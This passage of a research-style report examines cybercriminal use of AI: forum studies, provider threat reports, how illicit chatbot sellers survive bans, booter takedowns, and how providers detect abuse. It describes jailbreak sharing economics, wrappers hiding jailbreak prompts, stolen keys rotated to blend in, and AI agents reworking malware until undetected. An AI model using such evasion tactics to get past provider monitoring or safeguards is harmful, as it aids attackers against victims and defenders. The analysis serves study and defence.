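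One of the low-paying "methods" that Hughes and colleagues reproduce explains how to get ChatGPT to write an e-book and how to sell it. They found no comparable exchange of advice on prompts for writing malware. When one member posted a tutorial on using DeepSeek to get malware past antivirus software, another replied that threat analysts should celebrate, because work like this would cut their workday to an hour.

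Some of the lessons come from chatbots. Members trying to build a reputation post long, bulleted explanations, clearly written by a model, of basic security concepts. This irritates people who came to the forum to talk to other people. Hughes and colleagues argue that newcomers value the company and the hacker identity as much as the knowledge, so a chatbot is a poor substitute for a forum even when its answers are good.

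People who don't want to learn can hire someone. Sophos has seen more offers to hire or work with AI specialists since January 2026, including ads for prompt engineers from recruiters who were already looking for programmers and con artists. In the first half of 2025, Dupont and colleagues found specialists advertising their services. Some said they had built AI systems for legitimate companies, and others offered to set up and host a model for customers who lacked the hardware or expertise. One seller offered a system, adapted to each buyer's scam, that would phone victims and talk to them like a real person.

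A buyer who hires a specialist gets a finished tool but doesn't learn how to build the next one. Demand for specialists is weak evidence that the tools are hard to use, since few people would pay for something they could get by asking a chatbot.

### Three years of forum threads

Hughes and colleagues did the largest study of how forum members use AI. They searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept 97,895 threads from November 2022 to 10 December 2025. They read 3,203 of these closely: 300 chosen at random, 300 spread across topics, and 2,603 that an AI model had identified as being about AI-assisted coding. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

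Despite curiosity about criminal chatbots, fewer than 25 threads mentioned WormGPT in any month. Many reviewers did not find such chatbots particularly useful, and users reported that the chatbots could not produce working code without expert guidance. The researchers saw no significant evidence that beginners had used one to learn hacking or build a working tool.

Members who praised AI were mostly using ordinary chatbots, often for their day jobs or hobbies. One had tried ten scripts for sorting email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Several warned that users need to know some programming to find the broken part of the code and ask for the right fix. Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI mainly saves time for people who can already code, and that these people spend some of the saved time checking its work.

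The researchers found no credible account of a member using AI to discover a new vulnerability or to make remote-control malware harder to detect, and no serious malware for sale with a language model built into it. These findings rest on what members did not say, but the researchers have reason to take them seriously because AI is a fashionable subject and anyone who could demonstrate a repeatable method would gain customers and prestige. Members did discuss AI at length in the areas where it was making a difference.

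Those areas were mostly bulk, low-profit schemes such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. One member who sold sexual content under a false identity described using a cloned voice with customers, and occasionally an altered face on video, to win their trust. But AI also hurt some of these businesses. Romance scammers complained that potential victims were now talking to chatbots instead, and owners of spam websites blamed Google's AI summaries for taking their visitors.

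Better coding tools may matter less to criminals than to software companies, because most cybercrime relies on existing scripts. A beginner can buy one or wait until its seller gives it away. Finding customers, moving money and avoiding bans are often harder. The researchers saw almost no discussion of AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) taking over that work.

Hughes and colleagues also credit the safeguards. When jailbreaks last only a few days, a determined person can still find new ones, but it is hard to build a large operation on them.

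Their second sample extends to 10 July 2026 and brings the total to 175,290 threads, of which they read another 575. If the archive covered the same forums throughout, the number of matching threads rose from about 2,600 a month to about 11,000. Although many people turned to Claude that year, beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. Others announced programs they had finished with AI's help, then complained that they could not make money from them. Prices for software work were also falling, and a coding assistant gives a seller little advantage once every competitor has one.

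The evidence for 2026 is weaker than for earlier years. An AI model selected 548 of the 575 threads, and the researchers had found that such selection exaggerates how much members talk about coding with AI. But a separate count of threads mentioning Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026, so the adoption is probably real.

The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* tells industry "don't panic yet". It says the more immediate danger is that companies will adopt poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could then attack with little skill.

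### Curiosity and doubt in early 2025

Dupont and colleagues looked at fewer conversations but included more exclusive forums. They selected 163 threads from the 12,707 returned by a search of a threat intelligence company's archive. They excluded bare lists of tools and discussions of AI-generated sexual images or automated cryptocurrency trading. The 163 threads contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums.

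They interpreted the conversations using the theory of diffusion of innovations, which the sociologist Everett Rogers developed in the 1960s. In this theory, a person first hears about an innovation, then forms an opinion of it, decides whether to adopt it, uses it, and either confirms or reverses the decision. Across a population, adoption tends to follow an S-shaped curve. It starts slowly among "innovators", the first 2.5%, speeds up as respected early adopters persuade the majority, and levels off when only the most reluctant are left.

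By this account, criminal use of AI in the first half of 2025 was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity". A small core of innovators was arguing about which tools to use and for what. Fraud looked more promising to them than malware. Rogers also observed that people adopt an innovation more readily when they can see it working for others, but successful criminals on a forum have good reason to keep quiet.

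Concerns about AI made up 17.6% of the material, and half of those were doubts about whether it was useful. Members described AI-generated code as full of mistakes, and one compared giving a model a programming project to "handing a toddler a power tool". Others worried about logging. They assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police, and one advised treating every new chat as a summons to an investigator's office.

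A model on the user's own computer would solve the logging problem, but another member mocked such models as toys with less than 1% of the power of commercial ones, a figure not based on measurement.

Some of the sceptics had a personal interest in playing down AI. Programmers who sell malware have as much reason to do so as chatbot sellers have to exaggerate what it can do. One member who insisted that good malware still took advanced knowledge added, "I am probably trying to protect my job out here".

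Seven months of conversation cannot show how far along the S-curve criminals were, because the curve measures how many people use something, not how many discuss it. Discussion can fall because a tool failed or because its use became routine, and use can even grow as discussion falls. Hughes and colleagues found that threads about writing articles with AI peaked early and then steadily declined, which they took as a sign of success, since people had less to ask once they knew how to do it. Discussion of criminal chatbots also fell, but they saw little sign that those tools had ever been useful.

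### Where AI comes up in fraud

The November 2026 study *All the Pieces Matter!* examines the stages of fraud at which people talk about AI. The researchers collected 373,024 posts and comments made between February 2018 and January 2026 in nine communities on Dread, the dark-web forum that hosts discussion but no sales. They assigned each community to one of six stages, from acquiring tools to laundering the proceeds, and searched for 32 terms related to AI.

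| Stage | What the communities discuss | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking and malware | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen payment cards | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Methods of fraud, including false refunds | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks and their defences | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
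| Extraction | Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

AI came up in only 0.30% of the posts and comments, and 62% of the mentions were in the hacking community. Mentions across the forum rose from 1.4 per month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 per month afterwards, but the execution community first mentioned AI in May 2024. In the hacking community, posts about AI now get about as many replies as other posts, which suggests that members now see AI as routine.

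The gap between preparation and execution is real but smaller than the totals suggest, because the execution community is tiny. Its members mentioned AI three times, compared with the roughly nine expected at the average rate for communities other than hacking. People who discuss forged documents mentioned AI slightly more often than those who discuss fraud methods, although the researchers class forgery as one of the later, operational stages.

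The labels also affect the result. A single community about banks represents all of execution, so a fraudster who writes phishing emails with ChatGPT would probably discuss it in the general fraud community, which counts as technique. The published search terms are mainly product names and expressions such as "LLM" and "deepfake". They do not include "AI" by itself, so the search would have missed posts that used only that term. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether AI has reached its limit in the later stages, has not arrived there yet, or is something people there prefer not to discuss on a semi-public forum.

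### Attacks that providers have seen

Providers' reports describe far more capable use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, an attacker went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

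The same report describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, kept modifying it until it was no longer detected. On the forums, Hughes and colleagues could find no credible account of a similar ability.

Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly wrote in May 2026 that attackers were moving from early trials to industrial-scale use of AI. CyberInsider reports that in one of the group's later cases, a financially motivated attacker used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large credential theft operation in less than six hours. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said that attackers' operations had also benefited from AI. In November, the group reported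 that attackers were increasingly moving beyond simple prompts to systems of agents that act on their own.

These reports are better evidence than forum posts of what attackers did. Anthropic can read the instructions people gave its model, and Google also investigates break-ins on behalf of victims. But Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, which it says are not typical. It also describes AI's contribution by comparing these attacks with what they would have required a year earlier. This is an expert judgement, because nobody observed the same people attempting the same attacks without AI.

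Anthropic's boldest conclusion is that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Some support comes from its separate study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to ITPro, the least skilled users averaged about 16 attack techniques and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic argues that low-risk and high-risk attackers now differ mainly in how well they get AI to link the steps of an attack.

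The number of techniques somebody tries is a poor measure of whether the attack worked. The choice of accounts may also have narrowed the gap. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* explains that Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. That probably left out many beginners who asked a few questions and gave up.

Muncaster (2026) reports in *Infosecurity Europe* that Halcyon, a security company specialising in ransomware, counted 38 underground posts about AI crime tools in December and 1,486 in February. The December count is suspiciously low for sources that included 77 Telegram channels and 20 dark-web forums, and a change in what Halcyon collected or searched for could account for much of the increase. Even if the increase is real, it measures advertising and discussion rather than what buyers achieved.

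### Why the evidence conflicts

One possible explanation, raised by both Sophos and by Dupont and colleagues, is that skilled criminals don't post about their methods. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real advance would have produced a visible market in tools and guides, as earlier advances did.

That reply is weaker for AI than for most criminal tools. When forum members asked for AI components, others generally told them to use the mainstream products, and Anthropic notes that anyone can download free software that automates much of an attack. Criminals who can get what they need from Claude and a free program don't need a market for it, and those who have automated their own attacks gain nothing by teaching competitors.

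The scepticism may partly reflect the researchers' reliance on open forums, but that can't explain all of it. Hughes and colleagues had no access to invitation-only groups, and Dread is a public discussion site. However, about 45% of the conversations in the study by Dupont and colleagues came from two forums they class as elite, and members there had many of the same doubts. These studies don't cover truly private groups.

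Models have also improved a lot since a member called AI-generated code "trash" in April 2025. The second sample that Hughes and colleagues took is the best check on whether this has helped beginners. Beginners in that sample were still struggling in mid-2026, when Anthropic was already seeing attacks that AI agents largely carried out.

The conflict also predates the latest models. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a romance scam bot and a service for creating false identities that ran on AI. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* adds that criminals in another of Anthropic's cases used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. Anthropic published this only weeks after the period in which Dupont and colleagues found little more than curiosity.

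The most convincing explanation is that the two kinds of evidence describe different people. Forum studies describe the typical member, while providers publish the exceptional cases. If AI multiplies the abilities a person already has, a beginner will gain little and an experienced group will gain a great deal. ShinyHunters was already stealing data on a large scale before these cases, and a state espionage service has expertise, so both fit Hughes and colleagues' account.

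Other cases fit it less well because they did not involve established groups. Anthropic describes an activist hacker who used stolen keys to attack several victims, and CyberScoop mentions an operation run by Chinese undergraduates that developed exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. These people may still have been good programmers, so the cases do not prove that AI can turn a complete beginner into an attacker.

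None of this shows that criminal chatbots make people more capable. The attackers in Anthropic's cases used Claude. Anthropic would not see a chatbot that ran on another company's model, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the most capable attackers may avoid Claude for that reason. Stolen access does recur in these cases. Besides the activist's keys, a ShinyHunters attacker used one victim's AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. For a skilled attacker, a working key to an ordinary model is probably worth more than a subscription to any criminal chatbot.

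## How the trade adapts to bans, takedowns and arrests

When a provider closes an account, a website deletes a group or the police arrest a seller, some of the people affected give up. Others move to another platform, withdraw into private groups, rename their product, change the model behind it, replace the lost accounts or claim that the product has a lawful purpose. Nobody has measured how common each response is in the AI trade, but researchers have studied how people in older criminal markets reacted to similar pressure.

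### Six ways to stay in business

Much of the best evidence comes from booters, websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A month's access typically costs $10 to $20, and many of the customers seem to be teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game.

In October 2016, HackForums closed the section where booter operators advertised, after its owner spoke to an FBI agent. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) reports that a replacement forum opened a few months later and attracted almost 800 members. It closed in April 2018, and later forums with the same name never caught on. Many operators set up their own Discord and Telegram channels instead. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) points out that this left customers with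 no central place to compare services. The channels were only slightly more private than the forum. Some made newcomers complete a small task before joining, but outsiders could generally read the messages.

Most members of a banned group may not leave the site. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) cites studies of two earlier rounds of bans on Reddit, in which about 15% and 20% of affected users left or went inactive. At those rates, about 34,000 to 46,000 of the 229,000 members of the jailbreaking group that Reddit banned in December 2025 would have done the same. This is a loose comparison because the earlier bans were aimed mainly at hateful groups, whose members may have been more attached to their groups.

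A new name can hide a product's history, but it also makes the product harder for old customers to find. After police seized 48 booters in December 2022, 25 came back, 19 of them at addresses that differed from the old ones mainly in the ending. By contrast, a company that rented servers to criminals used at least five other names before the FBI seized its main address in October 2026 (Martin, 2026, *FBI seizes 'bulletproof' hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*). Chatbot sellers have tended to take over a famous name instead of abandoning one. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes another WormGPT, unrelated to the original, that sells for $15 or $50 a month.

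Sellers can also keep the name and replace the model. Kriminal's operators already rent several models, so the service could survive losing one supplier. ReliaQuest sees a wider move from jailbroken commercial models to uncensored ones, which are weaker but more predictable. One forum user complained that OpenAI's models had become more censored with every update and had long been unusable. However, ReliaQuest gives no figures for this move, and nearly all the chatbot sellers that had lasted were still using commercial models at the end of 2025.

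People who lose accounts buy new ones, and some now look for accounts less likely to be banned, such as those with fewer restrictions that OpenAI and Anthropic give to vetted security professionals. ReliaQuest found a forum seller who first asked $140 for such an account and later as much as $600, citing high demand. Another user claimed to have paid $500 for one. ReliaQuest could not verify that the accounts were real, but several people asked how to get them.

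Finally, sellers claim that their products are legal. Booter operators say they sell "stress tests" for people who want to check their own servers, a disguise The Hacker News (2026) notes in its report on the seizure of 53 booter addresses in April 2026. WormGPT's "Ethical Hacking AI" label serves much the same purpose. Before the December 2022 seizures, investigators bought attacks from booters to establish whether the services were involved in crime. A test purchase from a chatbot would prove less, because a security tester and a thief may want the same code.

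### Sharing a jailbreak or keeping it secret

Someone who writes a good jailbreak can post it for credit or keep it within a small group, where it will probably last longer. As an invented example, suppose each person who uses a prompt has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of bringing it to the provider's attention, and the provider then blocks it at once.

| People using the prompt | Average life | Total use |
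|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 100 days | About 1,000 person-days |
| 100 | About 10 days | About 1,000 person-days |
| 1,000 | About 1 day | About 1,000 person-days |

Under these assumptions, sharing the prompt more widely doesn't increase its total use, but it does make the prompt stop working sooner. A hobbyist who wants recognition may prefer 1,000 users for a day, while a fraudster who needs the same prompt every week would be better off with ten users for three months. A prompt posted in public probably stops working even sooner than the table suggests, because the provider's staff can read the post.

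How much people lose by sharing a jailbreak also depends on how quickly the provider reacts. The famous prompts in Shen and colleagues' 2023 collection were public for months before OpenAI blocked them, so their writers lost little by posting them. Public prompts now often last only days, so people lose more by posting them.

It is less clear that obscurity protected prompts in 2023. After OpenAI's November update, three of 129 prompts from small clusters still worked well, compared with none of the 55 from large clusters. That difference could easily be chance, because if prompts from large clusters had the same 2.3% survival rate, a sample of 55 would contain no survivors about 27% of the time.

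A wrapper lets a seller charge many customers without showing them the jailbreak prompt. But the model's provider still receives the prompt with every message, so more customers mean more chances for the provider to notice it. Customers can also often get the chatbot to reveal it.

Fear of arrest can make people share things they would otherwise keep private. In September 2016, the creator of Mirai, malware that hijacked internet-connected devices and used them for denial-of-service attacks, posted its source code on HackForums. According to Collier and colleagues, the creator apparently expected to be arrested and wanted an excuse for having a copy.

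### How fast bans must come to ruin a seller

Bans cost sellers money even when the sellers stay in business. Suppose a seller earns $1,500 a month from 50 subscribers who pay $30 each. The service runs on five accounts that cost $50 each, and the provider bans all five every L days. The seller spends $250 to replace them 30/L times a month, so the accounts cost $7,500/L a month.

| Days between bans (L) | Cost of accounts per month | Seller's profit |
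|---|---|---|
| 30 | $250 | $1,250 |
| 10 | $750 | $750 |
| 5 | $1,500 | $0 |
| 3 | $2,500 | A loss of $1,000 |

The seller breaks even when bans come every five days and loses money if they come more often. If the provider takes a month to notice the accounts, bans reduce the seller's profit by only a sixth.

Doubling the price of a new account hurts this seller as much as banning accounts twice as fast. At $6 per account, the lowest price implied by the 97% discounts that Google's researchers found, the provider would have to ban all five accounts about every 14 hours. At $140, the opening price for the vetted accounts, it would have to ban them only every two weeks, and at $600 every two months.

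The example leaves out what the seller spends on hosting, advertising and the model itself, and it assumes that customers stay through every interruption. If ten of them left, income would fall to $1,200 and the seller would need bans to be at least 6.25 days apart. But the seller could raise prices or switch to an uncensored model, and a seller who steals accounts pays nothing for them. A provider may also ban the accounts one at a time, which would let the seller keep the service running.

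A seller who is losing money can keep subscribers' latest payments and disappear. Few could operate at a loss for long because, as Hughes and colleagues observe, criminal start-ups have no major source of outside investment.

### What happened to booters

Collier and colleagues studied whether police action reduced the number of attacks. They used a network of decoy computers, which attackers mistook for machines they could exploit, to count attacks. They then fitted a statistical model to the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the time of year and a rising trend, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction. They found five, each beginning around the time of a widely known event. The last column below multiplies the size of each fall by its length.

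| Event | Fall in attacks | Length | Equivalent in weeks without any attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Court sentences a man involved in the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Court sentences a Mirai author, among other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
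| FBI seizes 15 addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The researchers call the December 2018 operation the most effective. Relative to the size of the market, the forum's decision to close one section in 2016 had a slightly larger effect, although the market was smaller then. The researchers put less weight on the October 2018 fall because other things were disrupting booters at the time.

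Collier and colleagues looked for drops in attacks and then tried to explain them, so some of the matches could be coincidences. The differences between countries make that less likely. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe, while attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled. Dutch police had led the operation, and the researchers think booter users were taking revenge.

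*DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) studied the December 2018 operation independently, using traffic from a large internet exchange and two internet companies. It also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter was soon back at a new address. *Evidence based policing (of booters)*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, later put the recovery at about six weeks instead of ten. Both figures may be right, because attacks had been increasing and could have returned to their old level several weeks before they caught up with the trend.

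The operation that began in December 2022 was much larger and removed about half of the booters then working. Of the 48 that police seized, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours, but the new sites got 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks fell by 20–40% and recovered within about six weeks. Some of that fall may have been seasonal, because two of the four datasets also showed a drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable operation.

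In May 2023 police seized 11 booters. All 11 came back, and Vu and colleagues found no clear effect on the number of attacks. Nine of them had already returned after an earlier seizure, so their operators were known to be persistent. Those nine had also become quicker, typically getting a site running about an hour after registering its new address.

The number of attacks recovered, although the number of visitors to the seized booters did not. New, smaller booters probably took up much of the demand, and the two biggest services, which reported more than half of all attacks, survived both rounds of seizures. Some customers may have switched to other methods.

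Two cheap measures aimed at customers worked surprisingly well. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while those on American targets continued to rise. Growth in attacks on British targets resumed within a few months of the campaign's end. After PayPal closed booters' accounts, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin.

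### Drug markets and large forums

Drug markets recovered even more fully. In October 2013 the FBI shut down Silk Road, the first successful dark-web drug market, and arrested its operator. *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (Soska and Christin, 2015) draws on 1,908 snapshots of pages from 35 markets, 16 of which it analyses in detail. It estimates sales from the feedback that buyers had to leave after a purchase.

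Earlier in 2013, before police closed it, Silk Road was taking in about $300,000 a day. Its customers moved to two competitors, both of which closed within weeks, and one apparently took its customers' money. Even so, by late January 2014 total sales across these markets were far above their level before police closed Silk Road. In November 2014 a large police operation closed Silk Road's successor and several smaller markets, but total sales recovered to more than half of their previous level within weeks.

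Sellers prepared for closures by spreading out. Soska and Christin linked 29,258 seller names to 9,386 sellers, an average of about three each, although most sellers had only one name active at a time. Scams also did damage. After a theft from Silk Road's successor in early 2014, sales there fell rapidly until April, but sales did not fall at competing markets, where buyers could shop instead.

The police also seized RaidForums, a large forum for stolen data, in 2022, and at least three successors appeared. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) examines Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum that a series of technology companies cut off in late 2022. Part of its activity moved to Telegram, and the forum was back within weeks, but with about half as many posts and active users. Roughly 87% of the casual users left, compared with half of the core members. Nobody arrested the owner, who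 kept copies of everything and worked hard to restore the site.

The lasting effects of takedowns of booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, were mostly on particular sellers and casual customers. Of the booters seized in December 2022, 23 had not returned by the following autumn, and people on HackForums largely stopped insisting that booters were legal. After the December 2018 operation, one service came to dominate the market, with about 60% of the attacks. The total amount of trade took between three weeks and a few months to recover.

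Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) argues that it would be a success if booters became a niche service for committed criminals instead of a casual tool for teenagers, and that the aim is to ensure "the market never feels stable again".

### Police and platforms in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, police arrested the alleged administrator of XSS, a Russian-language crime forum with more than 50,000 members, and shut the forum down. SC Media's *Major Russian-language cybercrime forum XSS.is shut down, alleged admin arrested* (2026) reports that the suspect, a 38-year-old man in Kyiv, allegedly made more than €7 million as the forum's trusted escrow agent. XSS has since reappeared, but members trust it less.

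A new administrator can restore a forum's website much more easily than its members' trust. *Where is Dmitry going?* argues that signs of trustworthiness help determine where criminals move, so removing a guarantor may do more lasting damage than removing a server. XSS members also have reason to worry because a leaked database contains their nicknames, email addresses and IP addresses.

Europol and police in 14 countries also arrested 354 dark-web sellers and buyers between May 2025 and October 2026, or about 20 a month, according to *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (Zorz, 2026). Nobody has yet published an estimate of how the arrests affected sales.

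In October 2026 the authorities announced charges against a 20-year-old in North Macedonia who allegedly ran OLVX, a market for stolen logins and personal data. Kapko (2026), in *Authorities charge alleged OLVX cybercrime marketplace operator in North Macedonia*, reports sales of more than $500,000 since 2023. Greig (2026), in *North Macedonian police arrest alleged administrator behind OLVX cybercrime market*, reports over 1,500 seller accounts, which works out to average sales of about $330 per account. Sellers who earn so little have little to lose by opening an account elsewhere. Kapko dates the arrest to April, while Greig dates it to October.

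Telegram used to be relatively safe from such operations. In September 2024, a few weeks after French authorities arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, Telegram said it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, if it received a valid legal request. Its policy had previously allowed this only in terrorism cases. The change makes Telegram riskier for sellers, but researchers were still finding criminal chatbots for sale there in 2026. There seems to be no public count of how many sellers left.

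### Which lessons apply to AI goods

Wrappers are the AI goods most like booters, since both are cheap subscriptions for people with little skill and both often depend on somebody else's capacity. Several small booters disappeared along with Webstresser, probably because they had been reselling its attacks. An AI provider is better placed to stop wrappers than the police were to stop booters, because it supplies the model and can close a wrapper's account without a court order.

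Unlike booter customers, who had to find another booter when theirs closed, people who lose a wrapper can go straight to ChatGPT and try a free jailbreak. Closing wrappers may therefore reduce sellers' income much more than it reduces harmful use.

The researchers think the British advertisements worked because they corrected a widespread belief that booters were legal. Police could not honestly give the same warning to people looking for jailbreaks, because posting or reading one is usually not a crime. They could give it to people in Britain who search for nudification sites, because making sexual images without consent is now a crime there.

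Like sellers on drug markets, people who sell stolen accounts can list them in several places and move when one closes, so seizing a market will probably reduce supply only temporarily. Cancelling a stolen key makes it useless wherever the seller has listed it.

Providers can make every copy of a jailbreak prompt useless with one fix on their own servers, which has no equivalent in the drug trade.

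Downloadable weights are the hardest case because no such fix is possible, and the person using them may not need a seller or a website. The closest precedent is the Mirai malware, whose code stayed in use after its creators were arrested. In 2018, two years after the code became public, a court sentenced three men for creating and using it. *From Mirai to Gorilla*, by Weyns, Ferrero and colleagues, describes an attack service based on that code that was still operating in the summer of 2025.

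Even that comparison is too optimistic in one respect, because an uncensored model on a home computer doesn't need the customers, servers or network of hijacked devices that a service selling attacks depends on. Defenders can disrupt these, so such services rarely last long. The one that Weyns and colleagues studied lasted less than a year, which was unusually long for its kind.

Removing uncensored models from the big hosting sites could still deter some casual users. Most visitors to seized booters did not follow them to a new address, even when it was almost identical to the old one, and casual users of uncensored models may be no more persistent. Determined users would find copies elsewhere, but to keep up with newer commercial models they would need developers to keep releasing better open-weight models and somebody to keep removing the refusals.

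## What the structure means for providers' abuse monitoring

A provider cannot see what people do with an uncensored model on their own computers. But most criminal chatbots, and every working resold account, send requests to some provider's servers. That provider's options depend on how much it can learn from those requests and how sure it needs to be before it closes an account.

### From an alarm to a ban

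Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists six steps for dealing with abuse: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Detection relies heavily on classifiers, but staff, outside partners and public sources also supply leads. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

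Investigators then read the activity, look for other accounts belonging to the same people and, where they can, work out who those people are. After banning the accounts, the company uses what it has learned to improve its safeguards. Anthropic used automated checks and human investigation to find the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse, and updated its classifiers after studying them. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that Google also works with the police when appropriate.

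Anthropic went through most of these steps in May 2026, after a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily. Investigators looked further because the work was to take place at a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Its developers got some of their own access from grey-market resellers. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the relays, and told governments and the other affected AI companies, but the operator was back within days.

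### What each kind of good reveals

Public jailbreak prompts are the easiest goods for a provider to deal with, because its staff can copy them from Reddit or a prompt website, test them on every current model and train a classifier on the ones that work. Researchers have already collected some of these prompts. Iyer (2024) notes in *Studying Underground Market for Large Language Models* that Lin and colleagues made the prompts behind the 2023 chatbots available to other researchers.

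A match with a known jailbreak reveals little about the person who pasted it, who may be a hobbyist or a student, so it is a better reason to block the request than to close the account. Matching is also little help against people who write their own cover stories. Google Threat Intelligence Group found state-backed hackers who claimed to be security researchers, as real researchers also do. The group also found malware that used Gemini to write code, with a request that would probably look harmless to anyone who didn't know it came from malware.

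Wrappers are easier to detect than individual users because many buyers share a few accounts. Suppose each of a wrapper's 200 customers sends one plainly harmful request a month, and a classifier detects one in ten such requests. If each customer had a separate account, each account would have a 10% chance of being flagged that month. If the seller split the customers evenly across five accounts, each account would send 40 harmful requests and have a 98.5% chance of being flagged. Closing the five accounts would interrupt service for all 200 customers, although the provider would still not know who they were.

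The seller's hidden instructions also reach the provider with every message, but they may look ordinary. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps that promised human matches, exchanging about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. According to Anthropic, the instructions resembled those of a normal companion chatbot, and no single exchange revealed the deception. A classifier that read one conversation at a time would have had little evidence of it. However, most of the accounts had links to Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic's general checks for account abuse often catch accounts with such links.

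Some wrappers run on legitimate bot-hosting sites, which can see more than the model's provider because they know who made each bot and who is using it. Iyer criticises one of these sites, FlowGPT, for offering unrestricted access without clear rules, and wants hosting sites to set and enforce them.

Resold access often produces usage that doesn't fit the account. Anthropic found that one apparent user was a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The account was new and had a randomly generated email address, and its logins came through proxies that a banned account farm had also used. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends that providers analyse network data associated with relays, and says such data has helped its own work against them.

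Anthropic tries to trace groups of accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. It attributed one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to people affiliated with Alibaba, who were collecting Claude's answers to train Qwen. When Anthropic banned the pool, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so closing a shared relay can disrupt several customers at once.

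Misuse of a stolen key is harder to spot because the thief's requests arrive mixed with the owner's. The activist hacker in Anthropic's report worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching among them so that the requests blended in. A ban every five days would ruin the seller in the earlier example, but this attacker worked for much longer than that and paid nothing for replacements. Banning the account would also punish the victim, so the provider has to cancel the key and warn its owner.

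Some resellers pass few of their customers' requests to the provider whose access they claim to sell. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap Claude access but sent customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' own Claude logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Anthropic could look for misuse of the stolen logins, but not for abuse in the customers' requests, which went elsewhere.

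When someone uses an uncensored model, a commercial provider may still see part of the work if that person also needs a commercial model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's model. The 2025 report of the same title mentions an operation, probably Russian, that had returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed meant for other models.

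Otherwise, investigators have to start from what the model helped produce. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that criminals planning a mass attack had written a program to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. It did not believe they had used Gemini, but was highly confident that some model had helped, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google worked with the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack. It could do this without knowing which model the criminals had used, but it had no account to ban.

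### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's one million accounts are abusive, and a classifier that reads conversations catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts. It would flag 99 abusive accounts and 9,999 honest ones, so only about 1% of the flagged accounts would be abusive. An investigator who spent half an hour on each would need more than two years of full-time work to check them all.

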